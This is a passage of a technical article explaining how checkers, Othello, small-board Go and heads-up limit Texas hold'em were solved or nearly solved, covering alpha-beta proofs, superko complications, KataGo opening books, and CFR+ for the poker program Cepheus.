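The group made a rough calculation of how much forced captures reduce the search. It assumed that a game lasts 70 plies, that 23 of them are captures with only one legal move, and that the player to move has eight choices on the rest. An alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would then examine about 8^(47/2), or 10^21, positions. With eight choices on every ply, it would examine 8^(70/2), about 24 billion times as many. Even 10^21 positions were too many to search, but the actual proof examined only 10^14 because the databases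 cut off the ends of the lines and the manager carefully selected what to search.

### What the checkers program can do

With the solution, a program can play either colour from the starting position and never lose. The game is a draw under perfect play, so the strategy has zero exploitability.

The group stored only the top of the tree, because storing every line down to the databases would have taken many tens of terabytes. When a game goes past the end of a stored line, the solver searches again, which takes roughly two minutes.

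The program is also not guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes, since the proof required only a draw. The databases show whether a position with ten pieces or fewer is won, but not how far away the win is. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a risk that Chinook would keep moving in a won position without getting closer to winning, although they had not seen this in practice.

### Othello and its two layers of predictions

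Othello players take turns placing discs on the board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all trapped discs then change colour. A player who cannot do this passes. When neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins.

Discs never leave the board, so Othello has no endgames with only a few pieces like those in checkers. The game begins with 60 empty squares, and each move fills one. Takizawa used alpha-beta search all the way to the end and divided the work at two points, the first with 50 squares empty, after ten moves, and the second with 36 empty, after another fourteen.

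Othello has 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting rotations and reflections as the same position and excluding positions without a legal move. Takizawa had Edax, a strong Othello program, evaluate each for ten seconds, which adds up to about 340 days on one processor core. Positions that looked close to a draw got more time.

He then used these estimates to choose a small set of positions whose values would settle the game. From the opening position, his algorithm followed only the best move wherever it predicted a win for the player to move, since one winning move is enough. Everywhere else it followed every legal move. Where two moves seemed equally good, he preferred positions that occurred often in a collection of 61,549 human games. The set contained 2,587 positions, fewer than one in a thousand. If the predictions for all of them were correct, the opening position had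 to be a draw.

For each of these positions, a second algorithm listed positions with 36 empty squares whose predicted values, if correct, would prove the prediction for the earlier position. Edax solved the listed positions exactly. Whenever an exact value contradicted an estimate, Takizawa added it to the known results and ran the algorithm again, which could list different positions. A prediction counted as proved once the algorithm listed no more positions to solve, so a bad estimate could slow the proof but not make it wrong.

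All 2,587 predictions were correct. The proof used 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions to solve them. At the speed Takizawa gives for Edax, a single 3 GHz core would have needed about 1,300 years.

Search limits of −1 and +1 discs are enough to distinguish a win, a draw and a loss, so Edax did not have to find the exact margin in each position, which can be anything from −64 to +64. Narrow limits also let alpha-beta search prune more. Takizawa began with limits of −3 and +3 because he was not yet sure that the game was a draw, and with these he could have kept the results if the first player had turned out to lose by two discs.

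When Edax plays a normal game, it also saves time by skipping moves that look bad in a shallow search, which would invalidate a proof. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, explained in *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a forum thread started by the user ernest, that Edax turns this shortcut off when it solves a position. He also read and approved Takizawa's changes to the program, which widen the limits in the preliminary searches so that Edax has better moves to try first, and leave the final search unchanged.

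The draw, which expert players had predicted, did not surprise Takizawa. It did surprise Lance Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023), because the game isn't symmetric between the players and could have ended with many other margins. Since a draw is a margin of zero, a program that never loses also guarantees the best margin that anyone can guarantee from the start. Its exploitability is therefore zero whether one counts wins or discs.

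### Positions that already look decided

Much of the work in both proofs went into positions that a strong player would have considered already decided.

A proof tree includes every legal reply for the opponent, and most legal replies are bad. A strong program skips the bad ones in a real game because no sensible opponent would play them. The proof must hold against every opponent, including one who plays badly, so it has to follow each of these replies until it reaches a known result.

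In checkers, Schaeffer and colleagues spent the vast majority of their search effort turning likely wins and losses into proven ones. The losing side can delay reaching a database position with a known loss by making terrible moves, such as giving up a checker for nothing. They completed the proof for the White Doctor at the first threshold of 125 points in one month, then spent eight months raising the threshold and looking for bugs. When they thought they had finished, they found that the program had accidentally dropped some positions in which one side was at least seven checkers ahead. Filling in these trivial cases took them until January 2005.

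In Othello, Takizawa found that much of the computation went into positions with 36 empty squares where Edax's estimate already gave one side a clear advantage, and some of these took very long to solve. He suspects that Edax's evaluations are inaccurate for positions that rarely occur in real games. That would worsen its move ordering, so a program tuned for good play can be slow to prove that a weak move loses.

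The checkers proof at a threshold of 125 counted every position with an estimated score beyond that margin as won. These results were probably correct for nearly every position, but the proof was not a certificate that the program could not be beaten, because one wrong estimate could have hidden a way to beat it. Takizawa rejects such cutoffs for the same reason, saying that a solution cannot leave out positions just because their estimated scores exceed some limit.

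### "Just above the criteria"

A weak solution needs a proof of the game's value and a strategy that achieves it with reasonable resources, which Allis put at several minutes per move. Takizawa describes his Othello result as "just above the criteria for weakly solving" the game. His doubt concerns the strategy, since the proof that Othello is a draw doesn't depend on how long each move takes to compute.

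Takizawa's program looks up its moves in the table of results while more than 36 squares are empty. After that, it relies on Edax to search to the end of the game. Solving the average position with 36 empty squares in the proof required searching about a billion positions, or roughly half a minute on one 3 GHz core. But the borderline positions require far more searching, and an opponent who knows the program can steer towards them.

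Takizawa argues that the demands are still reasonable because personal computers keep improving. He could have reduced them by storing moves for the hardest positions with 35 or fewer empty squares, but he left this out to announce the result sooner. Whether Othello counts as weakly solved therefore depends partly on the computer used and the time allowed. His program cannot be exploited if it has unlimited time, but if it has to move before its search finishes, the proof does not cover that move.

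In his later work on semi-strong solutions, Takizawa removes the phrase "reasonable resources" from the definition. Under this definition, a solution must provide correct values and moves for a specified set of positions, and its author separately states how large the files are and how much time and memory they need.

### Semi-strong solving on a smaller board

Takizawa proposed the name "semi-strong" at the end of his 2023 paper, because his Othello program may settle for a draw after an opponent's blunder. He later developed a method for computing semi-strong solutions and tried it on 6×6 Othello.

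Such a solution has to work whether the perfect player moves first or second. If several moves are equally good, a fixed rule picks one, because the choice affects which positions can follow.

The small game from the explanation of alpha-beta pruning shows what this adds. The first player can draw by playing A, and the three replies to C give the first player a draw, a loss and a win. Alpha-beta search stops at the first of these replies, after five entries. A program that plays from this proof answers C with reply 1 and draws, although reply 2 would have won. For a semi-strong solution, the search has to find the second player's best answer to every mistake. It therefore continues to reply 2 and stops there, after six of the nine entries, because no reply can be better than a win.

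Takizawa calls his method reopening alpha-beta because it widens the search limits again at positions where the solution requires an exact value, and prunes normally everywhere else. With perfect move ordering, the number of positions it searches grows no faster than d × b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves per position and d is the length of the game. An ordinary alpha-beta proof grows like b^(d/2), so the number of positions increases by a factor at most proportional to the length of the game.

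On the 6×6 board, Takizawa counted these distinct positions:

| Computation | Positions |
|---|---|
| Weak solution | 1.34 billion |
| Semi-strong solution, needed to play | 97 million |
| Semi-strong solution, needed only to check the proof | 42.9 billion |
| All reachable positions with up to 25 discs | more than 4.47 trillion |

The semi-strong computation covered 32.1 times as many positions as the weak one, and the game starts with 32 empty squares. The formula gives a factor of this kind but does not fix the constant in front, so the close match is partly luck. For Connect Four, where Takizawa used known values to order the moves perfectly and counted only wins, draws and losses, the factor was about 5. The Othello counts leave out the searches that found the best move to try first, so they measure the size of the proof rather than the total work.

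A program needs only 97 million positions, fewer than the weak proof examined, to play perfectly against an opponent who makes mistakes. Takizawa suggests that this is because the best move in Othello often leaves the opponent with few legal replies. The semi-strong solution follows the best move, whereas an alpha-beta proof accepts any move that reaches the required result. Most of the 43 billion positions in the computation serve only to show that the stored moves are the best.

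Takizawa has published the 6×6 solution as files totaling 138.4 gigabytes. Another group had earlier reported a strong solution of the same game, computed on a network of volunteers' machines, but as far as he could find, they released only a paper, not the table of values. He has not yet computed a semi-strong solution for the 8×8 board, where the weak proof alone required searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions.

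## Go on small boards

Go stones can be removed from the board, unlike Othello discs, so a game can return to an earlier position. Rule sets handle this repetition differently, and the choice of rules affects how hard a board is to solve and sometimes the solution itself.

People normally play Go on a 19×19 grid, which is far too large to solve, but the rules work on any rectangle. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point, starting with Black. Adjacent stones of one colour form a block, and the empty points next to a block are its liberties. A player who fills a block's last liberty captures it and removes its stones. Most rule sets forbid suicide, a move that captures nothing and leaves the player's own block without a liberty. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row normally end the game. Under Chinese rules, players then score one point for each of their stones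 on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. White also receives komi, a fixed number of points to compensate for moving second.

In a ko, a player captures a single stone and the opponent could immediately capture back, restoring the previous position. The basic ko rule forbids this immediate recapture but still allows longer cycles. Positional superko prevents those cycles by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones. Situational superko forbids such a move only if the same player would be next to move as before.

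### Stones that nobody can capture

Erik van der Werf's 2004 doctoral thesis, *AI Techniques for the Game of Go*, describes MIGOS (Mini Go Solver), the program that first solved 5×5 Go. MIGOS uses alpha-beta search and needs a safe way to stop early, because a losing player can keep placing hopeless stones long after the result is clear. It uses a test that David Benson published in 1976 to find blocks with unconditional life, which the opponent cannot capture even if their owner passes for the rest of the game.

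This 5×5 position has one such block for each player:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | | B | | W | |
| **4** | | B | | W | |
| **3** | B | B | | W | W |
| **2** | | B | | W | |
| **1** | | B | | W | |

Black's block encloses two regions, a1–a2 and a4–a5. White can play at a5 but cannot then play at a4, because the two white stones would have no liberties, while Black's block would still have one at a1 or a2. The same is true of the lower region. White can never fill either region, so Black's block is safe even if Black never responds. White's block is safe for the same reason.

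Benson's test requires a block to have at least two enclosed regions in which every empty point touches the block. If other blocks help to enclose a region, those blocks must pass the test too. The program starts by treating all blocks of one colour as safe, removes those that fail, and repeats the check until no more blocks fail.

In the diagram, each player is sure of ten points (six stones and four enclosed points), and only the five points in column c are undecided. Black's final margin is therefore between −5 and +5. If the search is only testing whether Black can win by 6 or more, it can stop here. In other cases, MIGOS uses these two limits to prune more of the tree. It also skips moves inside either player's safe area, since they normally cannot change the result.

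### Pinning the score from both sides

Players can often reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order. MIGOS keeps a transposition table, which stores the score, best move and search depth for each position it has searched. When a position comes up again, the program can look up the result. It also checks for rotated and reflected versions of the position, and for versions with the colours swapped. On a square board these symmetries could cut the number of positions by a factor of almost 16, though the saving is smaller in practice. The table identifies positions by numerical keys, and there is a small risk that two positions share a key.

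MIGOS proves lower and upper bounds on a score by changing the komi. On the 5×6 board, Black wins when White receives 3.5 points of komi, so Black's margin without komi is at least 4. White wins with a komi of 4.5, so the margin is at most 4. If nobody knows what score to expect, the solver can start at zero and work upwards. Each time it proves that White cannot hold Black to the current score, it can raise the lower bound and search again from there.

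Van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk published the solution of every square board up to 5×5 in *Solving Go on small boards* (2003). In 2005, Slashdot readers quoted van der Werf's original announcement of 20 October 2002, along with figures of about four hours and 4.47 billion positions for the 5×5 search, but his thesis gives 2.7 hours.

Black wins all 25 points on the 5×5 board by starting in the centre, but loses by a point after starting at b2, one step diagonally from the centre. The loss was much harder to prove. The solver MIGOS had to search 36 plies deep, which took days, compared with 23 plies for the win from the centre.

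By 2009, van der Werf and Winands had an improved program, MIGOS II, and used it on rectangular boards of up to 30 points. The table gives some of their results. Where it has two figures, they are for the lower and upper bounds. The counts include repeat visits to the same position.

| Board | Black's margin | Positions searched | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 25 | 603 million | 14 minutes |
| 4×6 | 8 | 3.1 billion, 13.2 billion | 1.3 hours, 5.4 hours |
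| 3×8 | 24 | 120 billion | 1.9 days |
| 4×7 | 28 | 363 billion | 10.6 days |
| 5×6 | 4 | 214 billion for the lower bound | 4.5 days |
| 3×10 | at least 6 | 1.31 trillion for the lower bound | 30.8 days |

For the upper bound on 5×6, they divided the work by hand among several machines. On 3×10, two months of searching on one processor did not produce an upper bound, so the exact value remained unknown.

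The values follow no simple pattern from one board size to the next. Black wins all 24 points on 3×8 but only by 5 on 3×9. A partial search can also be misleading. On 3×7, MIGOS II found a 5-point win at 23 plies, which matched the result human analysts had published. It found nothing better until 39 plies, when it proved that Black wins all 21 points.

### When one position has two values

A transposition table works only if a position has the same value regardless of how the players reached it. This isn't true under superko, because the earlier positions in the game determine which moves are legal. Researchers call this the graph-history interaction problem.

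Suppose a player in position C can win only by making a capture that leads to position B. If the game has already passed through B, superko forbids the capture, and the search correctly stores C as a loss. If the search later reaches C by a route that avoids B, the capture is legal and C is a win, but a program that reuses the stored result will still treat it as a loss.

Van der Werf gives a real example in which the same four moves, played in two different orders, lead to the same arrangement of stones. After one order, the superko rule later stops White from replacing a captured stone, and Black captures a large group and wins by 17 points. After the other order, Black cannot use the same continuation and loses by 3 points.

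Storing a separate result for every history is safe, but the program can then hardly ever reuse one. On the 4×4 board, MIGOS took 3.3 seconds under basic ko and 1.1 hours under situational superko with full histories, about 1,200 times as long. Van der Werf also tried distinguishing positions only by the number of passes and captured stones. This took 14.8 seconds and avoided nearly all the errors, but he did not consider it good enough for a proof.

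For the larger boards, van der Werf and Winands used rules without superko. These rules combine basic ko with special conventions for long cycles and the end of the game, so that a position's value depends on only a few facts about its history, such as whether the last move was a ko capture. Their solutions apply to Go under those rules and had not yet been checked under superko.

### Expected Work Search

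In *Expected Work Search*, Randall, Müller and colleagues (2024) were the first to solve 5×5 Go under positional superko. Their program estimates how likely a move is to win and how much work it would take to prove the result, and uses both estimates to choose what to search next.

For a lost position, the program adds up the estimated costs of refuting every move. For a won position, the expected cost depends on the order in which the program tries the moves:

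expected work = cost of 1st move + (chance that the 1st fails) × cost of 2nd + (chance that the first two both fail) × cost of 3rd + …

Here is a small case with three moves and invented costs:

| Move | Cost | Chance of failing | Cost ÷ chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80% | 50 |
| B | 20 | 75% | 80 |
| C | 12 | 20% | 15 |

If the program tries them in the order A, B, C, it reaches C only if A and B both fail, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The expected work is 10 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.6 × 12 = 33.2. In the order C, A, B, it is 12 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.16 × 20 = 17.2. Randall and colleagues prove that sorting by the last column always gives the lowest expected work if the estimates are right and independent. Sorting only by the work each one takes would put A first.

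The program gets its first estimates from random games. It estimates a player's chance of winning from how often that player wins these games, and the search effort from the total number of legal moves at the positions along the way. As in the Othello proof, poor estimates can only slow the search.

The program reuses stored results under superko by replaying the stored proof on the new path and checking that its moves are still legal. Solving 5×5 took 5.25 hours and 2.6 billion positions, with six processes each handling one of White's replies to the centre opening. Black again wins all 25 points. Versions of the program that lacked either the win rates or the estimates of search effort did not finish within 24 hours.

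Randall and colleagues give 14.8 seconds as MIGOS's time on the 4×4 board without superko, but that is the time with van der Werf's approximate superko, so their comparison understates the slowdown.

### Reusing proofs under superko

Larger proofs take longer to replay. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes a quicker check for their solver, Sanko. Suppose Sanko has stored a proof that Black wins from a position, and then reaches that position by a new path. If one of Black's moves in the proof would recreate a position from the new path, that move is now illegal and Sanko cannot reuse the proof. If only White's moves would do so, White has fewer options than before, and Black still wins.

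If the original proof relied on superko to forbid a White move, the program reuses it only when the set of earlier positions is identical. A reused proof also must not count on territory where White captured a black stone earlier on the new path, since Black might be unable to play there without repeating a position.

Sanko needed 112 million search steps to solve 3×7 with this method and 664 billion when it could reuse results only for identical histories. With six threads, it solved 5×5 in 16 minutes, about 20 times as fast as Expected Work Search, partly because it ran on better hardware.

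Superko also undermines the shortcuts that MIGOS used to stop early. Benson's test shows that White cannot capture a black block, but Black may still have to capture white stones inside the enclosed regions to own the points there, and superko can forbid those captures. Sanko therefore uses a stricter test, which requires every point of a region, including those White occupies, to touch the block. It also does not apply the test when the block's owner has just passed. In one 3×3 example, Benson's test gives Black all nine points, but Black has just passed, so White can also pass and end the game at 3–3.

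Moves that look pointless can matter. On the 1×12 board with a komi of 1.5, Kharma and Schintke found a proof in which Black fills a point in its own territory and White immediately captures three stones. The sacrifice changes which positions can recur later, and Black needs it to win.

### A strategy for the wrong rules

Under MIGOS's rules, Black wins all 28 points on the 4×7 board. Kharma and Schintke proved that under positional superko Black wins by only 12. They replayed the best line that van der Werf and Winands had published and found that Black's 25th move is a mistake. White can reply at g2 instead of the published move, which limits Black to a win by at most 3.

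If Black attacks in the obvious way after g2, White makes a ko capture. Black cannot recapture because that would repeat an earlier position, and placing a stone anywhere else would expose Black's group to capture. Black has to pass, White passes too, and the game ends with White's group still on the board. Under MIGOS's rules, however, Black's pass lifts the ban on recapturing and the game needs a third pass to end, so Black retakes the ko and eventually captures everything.

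Under positional superko, an opponent can therefore hold a player who follows the published line to at most 3 points in a game worth 12, so the line is exploitable by at least 9 points. The same line is perfect play under the rules MIGOS used.

Van der Werf argued that a win under basic ko also holds under situational superko, because a player who can force a win does not need to repeat a position. He concluded that his 5×5 result did not depend on superko. Sanko and Expected Work Search confirm that result for positional superko, but the value of 4×7 differs between MIGOS's rules and positional superko, so the same cannot be assumed for other boards. The only other board known to differ is 2×2, which is a tie under MIGOS's rules and a one-point win for Black under positional superko.

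Kharma and Schintke also proved that Black wins by 4 on 5×6 under positional superko, the same result as under MIGOS's rules. On 3×10, where MIGOS II had found only a lower bound, they proved that Black wins by 8.

### Where 6×6 and 7×7 stand

Nobody has solved 6×6 Go. In 2009, van der Werf and Winands expected programs like theirs to solve it within five years. Kharma and Schintke estimate from the growth in their own results that Sanko would need at least 10^14 search steps, or about 50 days on their 192-thread machine. This estimate is optimistic, because they found that the work grows tenfold for every two to three points added to the board, and at the faster rate 6×6 would take the same machine about two years.

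There is no proof for 7×7 either. Researchers have solved some openings of 7×7 Killall-Go, a game with different rules. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) explains that White wins by making a single safe region, and Black gets two stones on the first move to compensate. Solving Killall-Go would therefore not give the score of ordinary 7×7 Go.

Human players have analysed 7×7 in detail. In *Largest solved go board?*, a forum thread started by the user iam3o5am, one contributor summarises a Chinese article on the analysis by Li Zhe. The article gives five main lines with the same first three moves and puts the right komi at 9. According to the summary, it calls the work a "study" and recommends checking it with an alpha-beta search. That caution is sensible because searches with MIGOS II exposed errors in published human solutions for several smaller boards.

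The most extensive evidence for boards of this size comes from the opening books of KataGo, a strong Go program. A book is a tree of recommended moves and estimated results. To build one, KataGo repeatedly picks positions in the tree and searches for the best move not yet included. It then searches again with that move also excluded, so that more of the search goes to moves it would otherwise neglect.

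KataGo's developers chose the komi for each book to match what they believe is the score under perfect play. With area scoring and positional superko, the komi values are 4 points for 6×6, 9 for 7×7, 10 for 8×8 and 7 for 9×9. Their 2023 book for 6×5 uses a komi of 4, and Kharma and Schintke later proved that value under the same superko rule. This agreement only mildly supports the method, because the 2009 result under MIGOS's rules was already known.

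The 7×7 book, from 2021, is the most convincing of these. Its assessment of the main lines in the first five to seven moves hardly changed as the book grew to as much as 50 times its earlier size. The developers think a program that followed the book and then searched deeply might be close to unbeatable, but they say that they have no proof and that the book almost certainly contains mistakes. KataGo misjudged one 7×7 line in live analysis, and only expanding the book corrected the error.

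The 9×9 books are much less certain. In February 2026, the developers made them about 70% larger, and the extra analysis changed the evaluations of some positions several moves into the game from draws to wins or losses.

KataGo's books can leave out an opponent's reply that the program rates as bad, but a proof must account for every reply. The books give good reason to expect a 9-point win for Black on 7×7, but they don't establish a limit on how much an opponent could gain by playing a move they leave out.

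## How Cepheus computed its poker strategy

In Connect Four, checkers, Othello and Go, both players see the whole board. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em hides two cards from each player, so the proof trees that solved those games don't work for it. The University of Alberta group instead computed Cepheus's strategy by self-play. Their algorithm started with a poor strategy for each seat. It then repeated two steps 1,579 times: it worked out which moves at every decision would have done better against the other seat, and adjusted the probabilities of the moves accordingly.

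### The game and its information sets

The dealer puts half a big blind into the pot, the other player puts in a full big blind, and each player gets two private cards. There are four rounds of betting. Three public cards appear before the second round, and one more appears before each of the last two. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by a fixed amount: one big blind in the first two rounds and two in the last two. Each round allows at most four bets, so nobody can lose more than 24 big blinds in a game. If neither player folds, the better hand wins the pot.

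A player choosing a move knows the betting so far, the public cards and their own two private cards. Before any public cards appear, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs. These 1,225 states form one information set.

The game has 3.16 × 10^17 states and 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Many of the information sets differ only in the names of the suits. For example, the 1,326 possible starting hands reduce to 169 types, because only the two ranks and whether the suits match matter at that stage. Removing these symmetries throughout the game leaves 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, about 23 times fewer. This is close to the maximum reduction of 24 times, since there are 24 ways to rename four suits.

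### Why a good strategy has to randomise

Burch (2017), in *Time and Space*, explains bluffing with a tiny poker situation. The bettor gets a jack or a king with equal probability, and the caller always has a queen. The bettor always bets with a king, and with a jack can check and lose 1 or bluff by betting. If the caller folds, the bettor wins 1. If the caller calls, the bettor wins 2 with a king and loses 2 with a jack.

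- A bettor who never bluffs averages 0, because the caller folds to every bet. The bettor wins 1 with a king and loses 1 with a jack.
- A bettor who always bluffs also averages 0, because the caller calls every bet. The bettor wins 2 with a king and loses 2 with a jack.
- A bettor who bluffs with a third of the jacks averages 1/3 whatever the caller does. If the caller folds, the king wins 1 and the jack loses 1/3 on average. If the caller calls, the king wins 2 and the jack loses 4/3.

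The value of this game to the bettor is 1/3. The caller can limit the bettor to that value by calling two thirds of the time, which makes bluffing and checking equally bad with a jack.

A proof tree would give the bettor a single move with a jack. A bettor who always makes the same move with a jack can guarantee only 0, so both strategies that such a tree could contain have an exploitability of 1/3. The correct strategy has to mix the two moves, which look equally good against a perfect caller.

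Working backwards from the end of the game also fails. Calling a bet loses 2 if the bettor never bluffs, but breaks even on average if the bettor always bluffs. A solver therefore cannot calculate the value of calling without the bettor's strategy for a jack, even in games where the bettor has a king, so it has to adjust early and late decisions together.

### From linear programs to self-play

The oldest way to solve such games is to list every deterministic strategy, meaning every way to pick one move at each information set, and put the average result of each pair of strategies in a table. The best mixture is then found by linear programming, a method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. This works for Kuhn poker, which has 12 information sets. Leduc poker has only 288, but Bowling and colleagues put its number of deterministic strategies at over 10^86.

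The sequence form, which I. V. Romanovskii introduced in 1962 and Daphne Koller and colleagues developed in the 1990s, avoids this list. It assigns each sequence of a player's own moves a number, which is the probability that the player would make all of them if the cards and the opponent allowed it. Suppose a player raises with a certain hand 60% of the time and, after raising and seeing the next cards, bets half the time. The sequence "raise, bet" gets 0.3, and the numbers for the different ways to continue after the raise must add up to 0.6. These constraints are linear, and the sequence form needs only about one number for each move at each information set.

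In 2005, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used the sequence form to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a research game with about four million information sets after removing symmetries. Efficient linear programming methods need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets, so heads-up limit Texas hold'em was still far too large to solve this way.

Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, needs memory only in proportion to the number of information sets. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* and used it on a simplified version of hold'em. They grouped hands of similar strength and made the program play every hand in a group the same way, which cut the game to 57 million information sets. Against an opponent with the same restriction, their strategy could lose at most 2.2 mbb/g.

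That figure does not carry over to the real game, because a real opponent can play hands in the same group differently. The Alberta group's competition program from the same year, Hyperborean 2007, also came from a variant of CFR, and a best response in full hold'em beats it by 298 mbb/g. To bring exploitability close to zero, the group decided to solve the game without grouping any hands.

### Three rounds of regret matching

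Regret is the amount a player would have gained by always choosing one particular action, compared with the probabilities the player actually used. If σ^t(a) is the probability of action a in round t and v^t(a) is the value of that action, the total regret after T rounds is

R^T(a) = sum over t = 1, …, T of [v^t(a) − sum over b of σ^t(b) × v^t(b)]

Regret matching, the rule CFR uses to choose actions, gives each action a probability proportional to its total regret if that regret is positive, and zero otherwise. If no action has positive regret, all actions get equal probability.

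CFR applies this rule separately at every information set, using *counterfactual* values for the actions. These weight each outcome by the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead to it, but leave out the player's own probability of reaching the information set, as if the player were trying to get there. Otherwise, a player who currently folds a hand at the start would never learn how to play it later. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at that player's information sets, so it is enough to reduce each of these separately.

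In the bluffing game, the players learn two decisions: whether to bet with a jack and whether to call with a queen. Let b be the probability of a bluff and c the probability of a call. With a jack, betting is worth 1 − 3c and checking is worth −1. With a queen, calling is worth 2b − 2 and folding is worth −(1 + b), summed over the cases where the bettor has a jack or a king. These formulas omit a factor of ½ for the deal, which would halve all the regrets without changing the probabilities. Both players start with equal probabilities and update at the same time.

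| Round | Bluff, call probability | Value of bet, check | Value of call, fold | Total regret for bet, check | Total regret for call, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | −0.5, −1 | −1, −1.5 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| 2 | 100%, 100% | −2, −1 | 0, −2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, −2.25 |
| 3 | 25%, 100% | −2, −1 | −1.5, −1.25 | −0.5, 1 | 0.25, −2 |

In round 1, betting with a jack is worth −0.5 and checking is worth −1, so the bettor's strategy, an even mix of the two, is worth −0.75. The regret is therefore 0.25 for betting and −0.25 for checking. Only betting has positive regret, so the bettor always bluffs in round 2. For similar reasons, the caller always calls. The bluff then loses 2 where a check would have lost 1, which adds 1 to the regret for checking. The regrets are now 0.25 for betting and 0.75 for checking, so the bettor bluffs a quarter of the time in round 3.

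The probabilities keep swinging, but their averages over all rounds approach the correct values of one third for bluffing and two thirds for calling. This happens because playing one fixed strategy against a series of opposing strategies gives the same average result as playing it against their average. A player's average regret is therefore the best possible result against the opponent's average strategy, minus the player's actual average winnings. Adding the two players' average regrets cancels the actual winnings, since one player's gain is the other's loss, and leaves the total that two best responses would win against the two average strategies. If both average regrets are below ε, this total is below 2ε, and the exploitability averaged over the two seats is below ε.

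### What CFR+ changes

Regret matching can be slow to return to an action that once did badly. Suppose an action has a total regret of −5 and then does better than the current strategy by 1. Its regret rises to −4, so the player still doesn't use it and may not for several more rounds. CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin devised, resets negative totals to zero after every round. The same gain of 1 then gives the action a total of 1, and the player uses it in the next round.

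The two rules differ in how quickly the caller switches to folding. Folding did so badly in round 2 that its regret fell to −2.25. From round 3 onward, the bettor rarely or never bluffs and folding is better than calling, but under the old rule the caller keeps calling every bet until round 7. If both players reset negative regrets to zero, the caller already folds about 62% of the time in round 4.

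Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-Up Limit Texas Hold'em*, list three other differences from earlier versions of CFR:

- The players update in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy.
- Every iteration covers the whole game. Many CFR programs update only a random sample.
- Later strategies count for more in the average. The strategy from round t has weight t.

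They also proved that the new update rule limits regret measured against a player who, in hindsight, may switch actions a fixed number of times. With ordinary regret matching, this regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even if the player switches only once. They suggest this partly explains why CFR+ is fast, since the best action often changes as the opponent learns.

In practice, CFR+ needed far fewer iterations than CFR. On random games with 1,000 strategies for each player, CFR+ reduced exploitability to 0.001 in 83 iterations, compared with 510 for CFR. CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 iterations, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000.

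### Fitting the computation onto a cluster

CFR normally stores two numbers for each action at each information set, its total regret and its average probability. At four bytes each, these would fill 262 terabytes for hold'em. Cepheus's computation took up less than 11 terabytes, excluding the average strategy, which accounts for half of the 262 terabytes. The rest of the reduction came from compressing the regrets to about a thirteenth of their size.

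To compress the regrets, the group multiplied each one by a scaling factor and truncated the result to a whole number. They then sorted the public cards and private hands so that similar situations were next to each other, which let the program predict each number from earlier ones and store only the error, which was usually small. CFR+ suits this kind of storage because it goes through all the values in every iteration, so the program can unpack a block, update it and pack it again. If the algorithm sampled at random, the program would have to unpack whole blocks to update a few values.

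Cutting off fractions also makes the regrets less accurate. Tammelin and colleagues tried eleven scaling factors on Rhode Island hold'em, and the strategy did not reach an exploitability of 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations with four of them. A larger factor keeps more detail but takes more space, so they had to tune the factor for the full game.

The group divided the game after the second betting round. The 63 betting sequences that lead to the third round, combined with 1,755 distinct sets of three public cards, make 110,565 subgames. One machine handled the opening part of the game and 199 others shared the subgames, each keeping its share on a local disk. In every iteration, the first machine sent out the probabilities of reaching each subgame with each private hand. The others updated their subgames and sent back the values of those hands. This took only about a gigabyte of traffic in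 each direction.

Each iteration took 61 minutes on average. The full run of 1,579 iterations took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, or about 900 years on a single core. The group spent some of that time computing an average strategy that it later discarded.

### How little the theorem guarantees

Tammelin and colleagues proved that the total regret at a single decision after T rounds is at most

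L√(|A|T)

where |A| is the number of actions and L is the largest possible difference between the values of two actions in one round. Ordinary regret matching has the same bound. Dividing by T gives an average regret of at most L√(|A|/T), which approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves it.

For the whole game, they add up the bounds for all the information sets. The average strategies then form an ε-equilibrium with

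ε = 2 × N × L × √k / √T

where N is the number of information sets for both players together and k is the largest number of actions at any of them. In hold'em, N is 1.38 × 10^13 after removing symmetries and k is 3, for fold, call and raise. L is 48 big blinds, the difference between winning 24 and losing 24. After 1,579 iterations, this gives

ε = 2 × (1.38 × 10^13) × 48 × √3 / √1579 ≈ 5.8 × 10^13 big blinds per game

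The theorem therefore guarantees only that neither player can gain more than about 58 trillion big blinds per game by changing strategy, which is uninformative because nobody can lose more than 24 big blinds in a game. The formula would require about 5 × 10^36 iterations to bring ε down to a thousandth of a big blind.

The bound is so loose because it assumes the worst case at every information set at once, although any one game passes through only a few of them. Zinkevich and colleagues had already pointed out that a much tighter bound was possible for poker. Burch later derived one for ordinary CFR by accounting for how chance and a player's own choices limit which information sets can matter together. He bounded the total regret after T iterations by 4,230√T big blinds for one seat and 8,292√T for the other. These bounds are far tighter, but after 1,579 iterations even the smaller one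 allows an average regret of 106 big blinds per game, and a player who learned nothing could not have an average regret above 48. Burch calculated that the smaller bound needs at least 7,767 iterations to fall below 48. Proving an exploitability of 1 mbb/g this way would take about 39 trillion iterations, or some 4.5 billion years at Cepheus's speed.

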